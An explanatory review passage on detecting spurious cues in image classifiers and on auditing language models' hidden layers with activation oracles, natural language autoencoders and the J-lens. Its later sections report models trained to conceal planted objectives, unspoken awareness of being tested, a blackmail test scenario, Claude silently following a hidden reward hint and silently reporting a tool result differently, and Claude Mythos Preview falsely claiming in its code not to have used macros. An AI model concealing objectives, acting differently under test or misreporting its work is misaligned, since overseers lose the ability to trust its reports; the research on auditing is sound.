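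The maps highlighted the tag, so an engineer who already suspected it could get some confirmation from them. They hardly indicated the blur, even for networks that relied on it.

The maps also highlighted the tag when a network ignored it. For the three similar methods, the similarity between a sound network's map and the ideal map for the tag was 0.41–0.48, almost as high as the 0.47–0.51 for faulty networks. A bright tag on a heat map is therefore poor evidence that the network uses the tag. Guided backpropagation was the best at highlighting a known tag but also the most prone to false alarms.

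The row for unknown cues is harder to interpret. It covers the case where an engineer has only films without the tag, and a high score would mean that a faulty network's maps look just like a sound one's. For the tag, the three similar methods scored only 0.32–0.35, so the maps did differ. Adebayo and colleagues still conclude that the maps would not alert anyone to an unknown tag. That seems right in practice, because the engineer has no second network to compare with, and a map of a film without the tag can't point to the tag. But the scores don't prove it. Two sound networks might also produce maps that differ this much.

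Concept vectors, the directions that an inspector obtains from example pictures, gave clearer results. Adebayo and colleagues tested the hand X-ray networks with concepts for the parts of the hand that a radiologist examines, such as the wrist and the finger joints. They found no detectable difference in these scores between faulty and sound networks. When they added the tag or the stripes as a concept, a difference appeared, and the method raised no false alarms on sound networks. They did not detect the blur even when they tested for it by name.

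Another type of explanation ranks the training images by how much each one influenced a prediction. For a tagged film, a faulty network's top-ranked training images included more tagged films. An engineer would see this only if she happened to pick a tagged film and noticed what the top images had in common. The ranking could even reassure her, because faulty networks scored higher on a common measure of its quality, the share of top images that belong to the right class.

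Adebayo and colleagues also considered ACE, which cuts images into segments and uses these as concepts, so nobody has to supply concepts in advance. ACE isolated the tag as a separate segment in only 25% of the examples they tried, and it failed for the stripes and the blur.

### What 200 people noticed

In the same study, 200 people judged dog-breed classifiers. About half had trained a machine-learning model, and 52 had no familiarity with the field. One group knew there might be spurious cues, and the other did not. Participants saw the predictions, with or without an explanation, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") how likely they were to recommend the classifier. The table gives the median ratings.

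| Explanation | Not told: sound network | Not told: faulty network | Told: sound network | Told: faulty network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept vectors | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method led people to reject faulty networks unless they had been warned about cues, and that even then only concept vectors did so, for visible cues. The ratings suggest that explanations helped slightly more than this conclusion implies. Among people who were not warned, all three methods lowered the median rating for faulty networks from 4 to 3, and Adebayo and colleagues mark these results as statistically significant. The median for sound networks stayed at 4 with heat maps or concept vectors.

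Still, a 3 is the middle of the scale. Someone who gives it is hesitating, and a hospital could easily use the classifier anyway. The influential images lowered the rating of sound networks just as much, so they seem to have made people more doubtful of networks in general.

### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations contain more information than this. They first criticised the measures, using a test with artificial heat maps in which the scores didn't make it obvious that pure noise was useless. On the measure for known cues, noise scored 0.965 and ideal maps scored 1.000. On the measure for unknown cues, noise scored 0.996 and ideal maps scored 0.991.

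They proposed to replace the person with a program. For each cue, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound networks to recognise simple computer-drawn shapes. They then trained a second classifier to tell faulty networks from sound ones, using the explanations from 70 networks of each kind. They tested it on the remaining 60, where guessing would be right half the time.

| Cue | Heat maps, flat shapes | Heat maps, 3D shapes | Concepts, flat shapes | Concepts, 3D shapes |
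|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small square | 79.9% | 100% | 71.5% | 59.5% |
| Stripe | 83.1% | 99.6% | 70.7% | 72.0% |
| Noise over the whole image | 71.7% | 98.7% | 74.4% | 56.9% |

Most surprisingly, for the 3D shapes, the program still identified faulty networks at least 98% of the time from heat maps of images that neither contained the cue nor belonged to the class that went with it. Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in these maps that would have let a person identify the faulty networks.

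This is only a partial answer to Adebayo and colleagues. The program had to learn from 70 networks with the same known fault, whereas the knee engineer has a single network and no idea what might be wrong with it. The published tests don't show whether a program trained on stripes would also recognise a network that relies on a square. The program may have detected a side effect of training on altered images rather than reliance on the cue. Still, the experiments suggest that better tools could get more information from explanations than people do by looking at them.

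### How much is a warning worth?

False alarms matter more when few networks are faulty. Suppose 10% of networks rely on a spurious cue, and a method flags 80% of the faulty ones and 40% of the sound ones. These rates are invented. Out of 1,000 networks:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Sound | 360 | 540 | 900 |
| Total | 440 | 560 | 1,000 |

Only 80 of the 440 flags are right, or about 18%. The absence of a flag is more informative, since it lowers the chance of a fault from 10% to 3.6%, but the method still misses 20 faulty networks. In a laboratory test with equal numbers of faulty and sound networks, 67% of the method's flags would be right.

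The scores of Cardozo and colleagues also come from balanced tests. If their program were equally accurate for faulty and sound networks, an accuracy of 98.7% would make 89% of its flags correct when one network in ten is faulty. An accuracy of 71.7% would make only 22% correct. (Combining many heat maps from the same network might improve on this.)

A method that raises many false alarms may still be useful if each alarm is specific and easy to test. If an alarm means only that something is wrong, the engineer faces a long search, and in the invented example she would search five or six networks for each fault she found. If the method instead points to the corner of the film, she can cover the corner and see at once whether the diagnosis changes.

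### Searching the last hidden layer

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, searched a hidden layer for such suggestions. They studied a network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection. Its last hidden layer has 2,048 units, and the score for a class is a weighted sum of their activations:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₂₀₄₈h₂₀₄₈ + b

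For every training image of a class, they listed the products w₁h₁, w₂h₂ and so on. They then found the principal components of these lists, the directions in which they vary most from image to image. If *v* is one of these directions, its contribution to the score is

(sum of the entries of *v*) × (how far the image's list lies from the average along *v*)

The contributions of all the components, plus a constant, add up exactly to the score, so the method reflects what the output uses as well as what the layer contains. In the earlier example, the layer held j + e and j − e, and the output did not depend on the exposure *e*. If exposure varies by a different amount from the joint, it gets its own component, (1/√2, −1/√2). The entries of this component add up to zero, so it contributes nothing to the score.

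For each class, a program took the 128 components with the most variation. It started from a plain grey image and changed it to increase each component's contribution, then kept the ten components whose images the network most confidently assigned to the class. A person looked at these images, the five training photographs with the largest contribution from each component, and heat maps for all of them. The person marked a component as spurious if three things were true:

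- The synthetic image mainly showed something that didn't belong to the class.
- All five photographs showed it too.
- The heat maps were brightest away from the real object.

One machine-learning researcher did this for all 1,000 classes in about 13 hours and marked 337 components. A second person checked them and removed the doubtful ones, which left 322 in 233 classes. Nobody had listed these cues beforehand. The network associated bird feeders with hummingbirds, graffiti with freight cars and eucalyptus leaves with koalas.

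Neuhaus and colleagues then looked for real photographs that showed the cue without the object, and found many that the network misclassified. Three other networks made the same mistakes. For example, they labelled pictures of bees on a feeder "hummingbird", although "bee" was an available class. The cues therefore came mainly from the training photographs, not from a quirk of one network.

They published a test set covering 100 of the cues, with 75 photographs for each. They included a photograph only if at least two of four networks had made the expected mistake. The set is useful for comparing networks, but it can't show how often a network would mistake an ordinary picture of a bird feeder for a hummingbird.

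The search also led to a repair that needs no retraining: deleting a spurious component's contribution whenever it raises the class score. The effect was measured by how well a network's score for a class separated real members of the class from pictures of the cue alone, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. For the network that had been searched, the average rose from 0.630 to 0.763, while accuracy on ordinary test images fell from 57.4% to 56.8%. More accurate networks had less to correct and gained much less, for example rising from 0.882 to 0.907.

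Other researchers had earlier examined the five most influential neurons for each class. They listed more cues (630 in 357 classes), but used looser criteria and missed the bird feeder. When Neuhaus and colleagues compared both methods on the same network, the top neurons for "hummingbird" all responded to similar photographs, while the components separated different groups of photographs. Some neurons also counted as a real feature for one class and a spurious cue for another. Combinations of neurons were more useful for finding spurious cues, at least in a layer with only about two neurons per class.

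For the knee engineer, this is the most promising method so far, but it has three limitations. The synthetic images are meaningful only if the network has been specially trained to resist tiny, deliberate changes to its input. For an ordinary network they would look like noise, and she would have to rely on the photographs. The search covers only ten components per class, so it could miss a spurious cue in the rest. The third criterion excludes any cue that coincides with the real object. If the classifier depended on how a scanner renders the joint, its heat maps would be brightest on the joint, and the labeller would judge the cue valid.

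### Looking for the odd one out

The DORA method of Bykov and colleagues assumes that a unit that detects a watermark or a tag should behave unlike the other units in its layer, because such marks are foreign to the task. For each unit, a program finds or synthesises the images that activate it most strongly, and it compares two units by how they respond to each other's images. A person then inspects the units that resemble no others.

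If the program uses synthetic images, it needs no data, which would help an engineer who has received a network without its training films. Bykov and colleagues report that the outlier units in popular image networks often responded to unwanted or spurious things. They had to judge for themselves which responses were spurious, because an unusual unit may detect something rare but relevant.

The assumption limits what the method can find. A unit for hospital tags would probably stand out in a knee classifier, but a classifier that used signs of the patient's sex or weight would have units for ordinary anatomy, which might not look odd.

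In one of their examples, the output unit for "Siberian husky" in a standard ImageNet network gave high scores to pictures with snowy backgrounds, and its highest to pictures of dog sleds. Unlike in the wolf example, nobody had selected photographs to produce this, and the snow counts in favour of the husky. Bykov's doctoral thesis, *Explaining Representations In Deep Neural Networks* (2026), combines this kind of search with a method that gives neurons written labels and another that breaks a decision down into a few labelled concepts.

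### Cues inherited from a general-purpose network

Many developers now build a medical classifier by taking a large network already trained on unlabelled or captioned images and training only a small classifier on its last hidden layer. A fault in the large network can then affect every classifier built on it.

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, looked for such faults without choosing a cue or even a task. Two images are similar to a network if the dot product of their activations is large. An extension of LRP divides this number among pairs of patches, one from each image, to show what makes the network treat the images as alike. (The journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* later published the work as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*.)

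They applied it to PubMedCLIP, a network trained on medical images and their captions. In the examples they show, the network represented two chest X-rays of COVID patients as similar because both had writing on them. A COVID detector built on this network was 88.6% accurate overall, but its accuracy differed greatly between its two sources of films. It correctly classified all 45 negative films from an older collection, but wrongly reported COVID in 10 of the 25 negative films from the collection that also supplied the positive ones.

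The writing would explain these errors, since positive and negative films from the same source may carry similar marks. An experiment that removed the writing would test this more directly. Comparing the detector's accuracy on the two collections would also have shown that something was wrong, though not what. Unlike that comparison, the heat maps work even when nobody has recorded where the films came from.

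The researchers did test the cues in ordinary photographs. CLIP, a general-purpose network from OpenAI, treated two pictures of garbage trucks as similar because both had a logo in the corner. Three networks matched photographs of fish by the people in them rather than by the fish.

| Network and task | Original images | Images where the cue no longer helps |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, types of truck | 85.0% | 80.5% |
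| SimCLR, types of fish | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins, types of fish | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Network trained on labels, types of truck | 83.8% | 83.2% |
| Network trained on labels, types of fish | 86.2% | 84.2% |

Kauffmann and colleagues attribute these faults mainly to the way the networks learn. CLIP learns to match pictures with captions, and any writing in a picture helps with that. To repair CLIP, they took one of its early hidden layers and removed the grids of units that responded most to text. Accuracy on trucks with an added logo rose from 80.5% to 85.0%, and accuracy on the original images did not fall.

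The researchers also found a cue that ordinary heat maps do not show clearly. A program for spotting manufacturing defects compared photographs of products pixel by pixel with photographs of flawless ones. Its heat maps were brightest on the real defects but also showed some unexplained activity in the background. When the researchers recalculated the maps to separate coarse detail from fine detail, they found that this activity came mostly from very fine detail unrelated to the defects. Switching to a better method of shrinking the photographs, which smooths fine detail away, raised the share of defects the program missed from 4% to 26%.

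That program was not a neural network. PatchCore, which uses a neural network's hidden layers, also did worse after the switch, with its score falling from 0.92 to 0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Blurring every image slightly before analysis restored the performance of both. A similar calculation might have exposed the blurred backgrounds that every method missed in the tests by Adebayo and colleagues. But someone first has to think of dividing an image by level of detail, which is already a guess about what kind of cue to expect.

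### Removing a cue with sparse features

In language models, researchers have tried sparse autoencoders for the same purpose. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses by their biographies, using training data in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. They listed the dictionary entries that most affected the classifier's output. A person read text that activated each one, decided which entries concerned gender, and switched those off. The classifier then relied much less on gender and was more accurate on biographies in which gender and profession were unrelated.

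This repair did not need a balanced set of biographies, unlike retraining the last layer, which worked for waterbirds. The inspector also did not have to name the cue in advance, because she could read the list and judge whether each entry was relevant to the job. Kantamneni and colleagues later found that simpler methods could also expose spurious correlations, so the dictionary may not be essential.

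The task made her judgement fairly easy, because most people can tell an entry for "she" from an entry for hospital work. In a knee classifier, an entry might stand for a bone texture that could be either an early sign of arthritis or a trace left by one make of scanner, and even a radiologist might not be able to tell which from examples.

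## Can the hidden layers of language models be audited?

A misleading cue in a language model is usually easier to name than a bone texture because the inputs are words, but people may still overlook it. For example, a hint in the prompt can steer the answer without the model mentioning it, or the model may behave differently when a prompt looks like a test.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) give a small example of such a hint. They asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd integer between 0 and 100, and it always gave one. When they added a line of code rewarding even numbers to the system prompt (the developer's instructions that come before a conversation), Claude almost always gave an even number, such as 42, and never mentioned the reward. The effect depended on the size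 of the reward and does not seem to occur through Anthropic's public interface.

Signs that a prompt is a test matter more, because developers test a model's behaviour before they release it. A model that behaved well only when it saw such signs would pass, and its result would be as poor a guide to ordinary use as the knee classifier's 95% score was to its performance in a clinic that tags every film. An audit searches for hidden or unintended behaviour of this kind. Auditors can learn a good deal just by talking to a model, so any tool that reads the hidden layers has to improve on conversation alone.

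### Asking a second model about the activations

Unlike a probe, an activation oracle takes questions in plain English. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made theirs by further training a copy of the model under study. An auditor runs the original model on some text and records the residual stream, a list of numbers, at one or more tokens. She inserts these lists into the copy where words would normally go, then types her question. The lists fit because both models have residual streams of the same width.

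*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes asking an oracle whether a model believed it was in evaluation or deployment. The researchers compared the oracle's scores for the two words, then asked again with the options reversed, in case the oracle favoured the one it read last.

Karvonen and colleagues trained each oracle on about a million examples, which took 90 hours on a high-end chip for a model with 70 billion parameters. According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), the standard training mixture contains questions about conversations, classification tasks with two possible answers, and passages where the oracle must predict the words before or after the recorded activations.

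*Building Better Activation Oracles* also describes a problem that makes oracles hard to evaluate. An oracle may reconstruct the text from the activations and then answer from that text. If an auditor asks whether the model has detected the trick in a puzzle, an oracle that reconstructs the puzzle could detect the trick itself and answer yes, whether or not the model had. Probes have a similar weakness, but an oracle is a language model and can work out far more on its own than a linear probe can.

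Oracles also make things up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained several with a simple recipe, and in a test about bypassing electronic locks, one explained the model's answer with an irrelevant remark about memorable brand names. They also found that rewording a question could shift the oracles' scores by 10%. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a study of safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between what the activations represent and what an oracle can put into words, so an oracle's failure to mention something is weak evidence that the activations don't represent it.

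### Translating activations into text and back

Oracles learn partly from questions whose answers researchers already know. Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, do not need such answers. They consist of two copies of the model under study:

1. The verbalizer receives one activation *h* from the model and writes a description of it, in fewer than 500 tokens.
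2. The reconstructor reads only the description and produces a list of numbers ĥ.
3. Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the error ‖h − ĥ‖², and rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to a small error.

This resembles a sparse autoencoder, with a piece of text in place of the strengths of dictionary entries. The usual score is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstructor recovers:

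score = 1 − (average error) / (average error from always guessing the mean activation)

At first the verbalizer wrote nonsense because it had never received an activation as input. The researchers therefore gave both copies preliminary training on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which read passages and listed what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of each. This preliminary training gave a score of 0.3–0.4, and the main training raised it to 0.6–0.8.

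Even a perfect score would not make a description true, because the training measures only the reconstruction error. The two copies could develop a private code in which, say, the word "moreover" means that the user is Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so the ordinary meaning of the words seems to carry most of the information. But in some early runs without the summaries, the text became gibberish while the score rose.

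A description can also score well while leaving out what an auditor most wants to know. If a suspicion of being tested accounts for 1% of the variation in the activations, a description that never mentions it could still score 0.99. These autoencoders scored only 0.6–0.8, which leaves 20–40% of the variation unaccounted for.

The verbalizer's descriptions also contain made-up details. For a passage about Korean historical records, the description named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Such a mistake probably worsens the reconstruction only slightly, because the reconstructor can recover much of an activation from a false detail on the right subject. False claims were common and did not become rarer with further training. Claims about the general theme of a text were true more often than claims about names or quotations. Claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were also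 more reliable. Deleting true claims from descriptions worsened the reconstructions more than deleting false ones, but the effect was too uneven to show whether any particular claim was true.

The researchers could check all these claims against the passage. They cannot look up whether the model suspects a test, so the error rate for claims of that kind is unknown. They can test such claims by editing the description and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly. In the example with the odd numbers, the verbalizer's description of the system prompt mentioned that even numbers earned a reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty", had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to Claude's activations at that point. Claude then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change. This is fairly good evidence that the description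 had captured something the answer depended on. In a similar experiment, changing a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" worked only about half the time.

The method uses about 500 tokens to describe each activation, so describing every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Many real audits involve longer transcripts.

### Words that a model is ready to say

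The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, needs no second language model. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, introduced it. For each layer, researchers measure how a small change to the residual stream at one token would affect the last layer at that token and all later ones. They average these effects over a thousand prompts to get a matrix J. The lens then gives every token in the vocabulary a score:

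scores = W × norm(J*h*)

Here W is the matrix that turns the model's last layer into predictions, and "norm" is a rescaling step. The highest-scoring tokens are those that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to produce now or later. Averaging is important because the effect in any single prompt also depends on how that prompt uses the concept.

For example, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was counting to five, the lens picked out "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The lens is mostly limited to concepts that correspond to a single token, and its results are hard to interpret in roughly the first third of the layers.

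The researchers found that only a few of these word directions were strongly active at a time. When the researchers suppressed these directions, models still wrote fluently but had difficulty with more complex reasoning. The researchers compare this small set of active concepts to the "global workspace" theory from neuroscience, in which information becomes conscious when many parts of the brain can use it. They take no position on whether language models have experiences. Neel Nanda replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model in one of several invited commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues.

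### Audits with a known answer

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues planted a fault in a language model, much as Adebayo and colleagues had done with X-ray classifiers, and ran an auditing game in which teams had to find it. The model had learned to aim for high scores from the reward model, the program that rates answers during training. The researchers first trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as one for chocolate in recipes. They then trained it to act on 47 of them and to conceal why.

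*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found the hidden objective. But according to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, earlier successes with this model depended on access to the training data. The result therefore doesn't show how much the hidden layers contributed.

People can play such a game only once, because they then know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced them with an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, and gave it 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to investigate. Each version had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and had been trained not to admit it. The agent could talk to the model and use one extra tool. It then made ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers ran it 16 times for every combination of model and tool.

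| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Uses the hidden layers? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue | No | 58.0% |
| Many varied prompts that make the model write the user's messages | No | 53.2% |
| Many varied openings that the model's answer has to follow | No | 51.6% |

In the last three rows, another language model generated the varied inputs. When the agent had to write these inputs itself, it did no better than with conversation alone.

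How much the hidden layers helped depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Five tools that used the hidden layers raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had received the milder of two kinds of training against confessing. For models that had learned it from example conversations, the rate stayed at about 34%. With the stronger training against confessing, success was 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points lower with the tools than without them.

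Some gains were much larger than these averages. One model criticised AI regulation whenever specific legislation came up. In the easiest version to audit, the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs by conversation alone, in 8 with a sparse autoencoder and in 14 with an activation oracle. But it also succeeded in 15 runs when another model supplied varied prompts, so it did not need access to the hidden layers.

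The agent sometimes failed to use good evidence. One model responded to impossible programming problems with code that passed the tests without solving the problem. The sparse autoencoder pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The success rates therefore reflect the agent's skill as well as the quality of the tools, and a more capable agent might benefit more from the same evidence. Steering models towards honesty often made them output confessions to faults they didn't have, which misled the agent.

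Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had more success when they tested their autoencoders on the model from Marks's game. An agent could identify the hidden cause using only conversation and one of these autoencoders, whereas agents with earlier tools could not reliably do so without the training data. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then read descriptions that attributed this to known biases of reward models. Ordinary sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. When the agent could search the invented documents, it found the answer almost at once and gained nothing from the descriptions.

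Some descriptions even named the Oxford study, which was not in the autoencoder's training data. The verbalizer had started as a copy of the model under audit, so its weights already held that knowledge, and it may have drawn the name from them instead of reading it from the activation. This hardly matters for finding the fault, but it makes the description weaker evidence of what the model represented at that moment. The choice of layer also mattered. Descriptions from autoencoders trained just before the model's midpoint mentioned reward models, while those from autoencoders trained two thirds of the way through mentioned only particular biases. An auditor may not know which layer to choose without already knowing what she is looking for.

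### Comparing neurons before and after training

An auditor who has an earlier version of a model can look for what has changed. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron before and after finetuning (further training on a smaller set of examples). They used the J-lens to find what a neuron adds to the output. This comparison works only if most neurons are readable.

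Shone and Dunlap tested the comparison on models with several kinds of planted behaviour. Some had a backdoor, meaning a particular trigger in the prompt set off the behaviour. Others had learned to misbehave in general after training on a narrow task. They found that finetuning reused functions the neurons already had, and that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. They also used neurons to detect harmful text without labelled examples. This generally worked better than searching for keywords, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labels.

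They then examined models that other researchers had trained to forget dangerous knowledge about computer security. Most of the training methods seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the work, explains that models could do badly on multiple-choice questions and still give the right answer the highest probability when researchers compared the answers directly. An ordinary exam would therefore have overstated how much these models had forgotten. In some of them, restoring a small number of neurons to their earlier state made suppressed answers rank first again.

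### Unspoken awareness of testing

Anthropic used natural language autoencoders to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, partly to find out whether the model recognised tests without saying so. In one safety test, the model learns that an engineer called Kyle is going to retire it and is having an affair, which gives it an opportunity for blackmail. In one transcript, Claude did not blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But the verbalizer's descriptions of the model's activations included the line "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

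Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured such awareness by having the verbalizer describe 50 random tokens from each response. They counted a transcript as aware if at least one of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. A language model did the grading and agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions. In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts counted as aware. In seven of those 10, Claude never mentioned a test in its written output. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the work, reports 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and under 1% for ordinary conversations with users.

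Counting a transcript as aware if even one of its 50 descriptions refers to a test makes false alarms more likely. Suppose each description has a 0.1% chance of wrongly referring to a test, independently of the others. Then 1 − 0.999⁵⁰ = 4.9% of transcripts will be counted as aware by mistake. With an error rate of 1%, it would be about 39%. To allow for this, the researchers applied the same rule to 50 ordinary coding sessions at Anthropic. It flagged two, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations. But with so few sessions, the true rate could easily be anywhere between about 0.5% and 14%. A rate slightly above 5% in an evaluation is therefore weak evidence of awareness, while 26% is hard to explain as chance.

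Nobody can observe directly whether the model recognises a test, so the researchers checked whether their measure rose and fell when it should. They obtained a direction by comparing the activations for a prompt stating that the model was being tested with those for a similar prompt without that statement. Adding this direction raised measured awareness in all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting the direction lowered it. This shows that the verbalizer can detect the direction, but not that Claude's activations contain it in ordinary tests.

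Another check avoids this weakness by changing only the prompt. The researchers had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like everyday requests. For instance, a chemistry exam question became a message from someone who had just made the compound in a laboratory. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same in all eleven, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

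The measure can also miss awareness that a model states in writing. In the blackmail test, Claude wrote about suspecting a test more often than the descriptions indicated. The 50 random tokens usually fell outside the short passage where it did so, and even descriptions of tokens next to that passage did not mention a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend the measure for comparing evaluations, not for estimating how strongly a model suspects a test.

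None of this shows that recognising a test changes what a model does, but *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* provides more direct evidence. During some safety tests, the J-lens picked out words such as "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed these representations, models sometimes behaved harmfully when they had not before. This is like painting out the tag on an X-ray, except that it changes the hidden layer instead of the input. As with any ablation, the removal may also have disturbed something else.

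### Faults that nobody planted

The main weakness of audits with a known answer is that planted behaviours may be unusually easy to find. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared models' activations on the first few tokens of random text before and after finetuning. The differences revealed the subject of the finetuning, even though the text was unrelated to it. Adding these differences to a model's activations made the model write text that resembled the finetuning data. An agent with access to these differences far outperformed agents that could only talk to the model.

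The signal weakened when Minder and colleagues mixed in unrelated conversations or used less finetuning data, and they conclude in *Narrow finetuning leaves clearly readable traces* that narrowly finetuned models may not be realistic. A fault that arises in ordinary training comes mixed with everything else the model learns. *AuditBench* may show the same problem. Its models that learned from example conversations also saw an equal number of ordinary ones, and tools that used the hidden layers hardly helped with these models. They differed from the other group in other ways too, so the mixture may not be the reason.

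Planted behaviours may be harder to find than accidental faults in one respect, because researchers often train models to conceal the behaviours they plant.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe an accidental fault in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one case the user had mentioned vodka, but the descriptions referred to Russian even before that word, and Claude still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In all five transcripts they examined, each with a different language, the descriptions mentioned that language well before Claude began to use it and rarely mentioned any other foreign language.

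The researchers suspected that someone had translated prompts into English for the training data but left the answers in the original language. They searched the data and found such examples. In training, slight signs that a user was not a native speaker had predicted the language of the answer. Nobody had planted this spurious cue or named it in advance.

Examining the hidden layers explained this fault, but a reader could see from the answers that something was wrong. The same was true when the researchers rigged a calculating tool to return 492 instead of 491. Claude used the tool but reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, a habit that automated tests of its behaviour had already picked up. The descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out the answer before using the tool, and an attribution graph supported this.

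In another case, Claude Mythos Preview had instructions not to use macros, a kind of programming shortcut. It used one anyway and added a line to its code stating that it had not. The code did not show why it added the false statement, but the descriptions referred to misleading a grader.

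## Are there limits that no better method could remove?

Mathematicians and computer scientists have shown that some kinds of inspection tool cannot answer certain questions, however much anyone improves them, and that some questions have more than one acceptable answer. Each result depends on assumptions, and most rule out less than they seem to. When an inspection misses a fault, a better tool might still have found it.

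### Different networks with the same attribution

A feature attribution method scores each part of an input by its influence on the output, as a heat map does for pixels. SHAP averages a feature's contribution over many combinations of the other features. Integrated gradients adds up the effects of small changes between a baseline, such as a black image, and the real input. Both methods are complete, meaning the attributions add up to the difference between the outputs for the input and the baseline. They are also linear, which means that if a network adds up separate functions of its features, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

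*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that such methods can fail at the basic task of finding out whether the output responds to changes in a feature near a given input. Suppose a knee classifier's score depends only on the brightness of the hospital's tag, which is 0.8 on one film and 0 in the baseline. Completeness then requires the tag's attribution to equal the score at 0.8 minus the score at 0.

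| Score as the tag gets brighter | Attribution | Does a small change from 0.8 matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from 0 to 1 at brightness 0.4, then stays at 1 | 1 | No |
| Rises steadily from 0 to 1 at 0.8, and keeps rising | 1 | Yes |
| Always 1 | 0 | No |
| Falls from 1 to 0 at 0.4, returns to 1 at 0.8, and keeps rising | 0 | Yes |

The attribution therefore does not reveal the answer in the last column. More generally, the proof shows that for any attribution and any behaviour near the input, some network has both. If a rule uses only the attribution to decide whether a network is sensitive to the feature, its worst-case rate of catching sensitive networks and its worst-case rate of clearing insensitive ones add up to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves. The theorem assumes that the network could be any of a wide range of functions, including simple ones made of straight pieces, and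 that the baseline extends beyond the range of changes in question.

An engineer can avoid the problem by running the network more often. Bilodeau and colleagues show that if the output cannot change too abruptly, testing enough random changes will expose any sizeable effect. In their example, it takes about 20,000 runs for a 90% chance of detecting an effect that involves ten pixels. By the same formula, an effect involving one pixel would take about five runs, and one involving twenty would take about 200 million. An engineer who already suspects the tag can paste the whole tag onto a film and run the network just once more.

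*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a limit on ranking correlated features, such as the tag and the disease, by importance. One classifier may rely more on the tag, while another that is equally accurate relies more on the disease. A ranking that is faithful to each classifier must then change from one to the other, so it cannot also be stable and rank every pair of features. A computer has checked the four-line proof. The result limits what we can learn about several networks from one ranking, but an engineer can still test a single network.

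### Why the smallest circuit is hard to find

Small circuits are easier to read, so many methods remove units one at a time until the behaviour breaks. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a toy example in which this stops too early. A network has two on/off inputs, *a* and *b*, and its output is on if an odd number of its six units are on:

- Unit 1 copies *b*.
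- Units 2 and 3 both copy *a*.
- Units 4 and 5 are both on if exactly one input is on.
- Unit 6 is always off.

Units 2 and 3 cancel each other, as do units 4 and 5, so the output is *b*. Suppose a program has reduced the network to units 1, 2 and 3. Removing any one of them gives wrong answers, so the program stops, although unit 1 alone would be enough.

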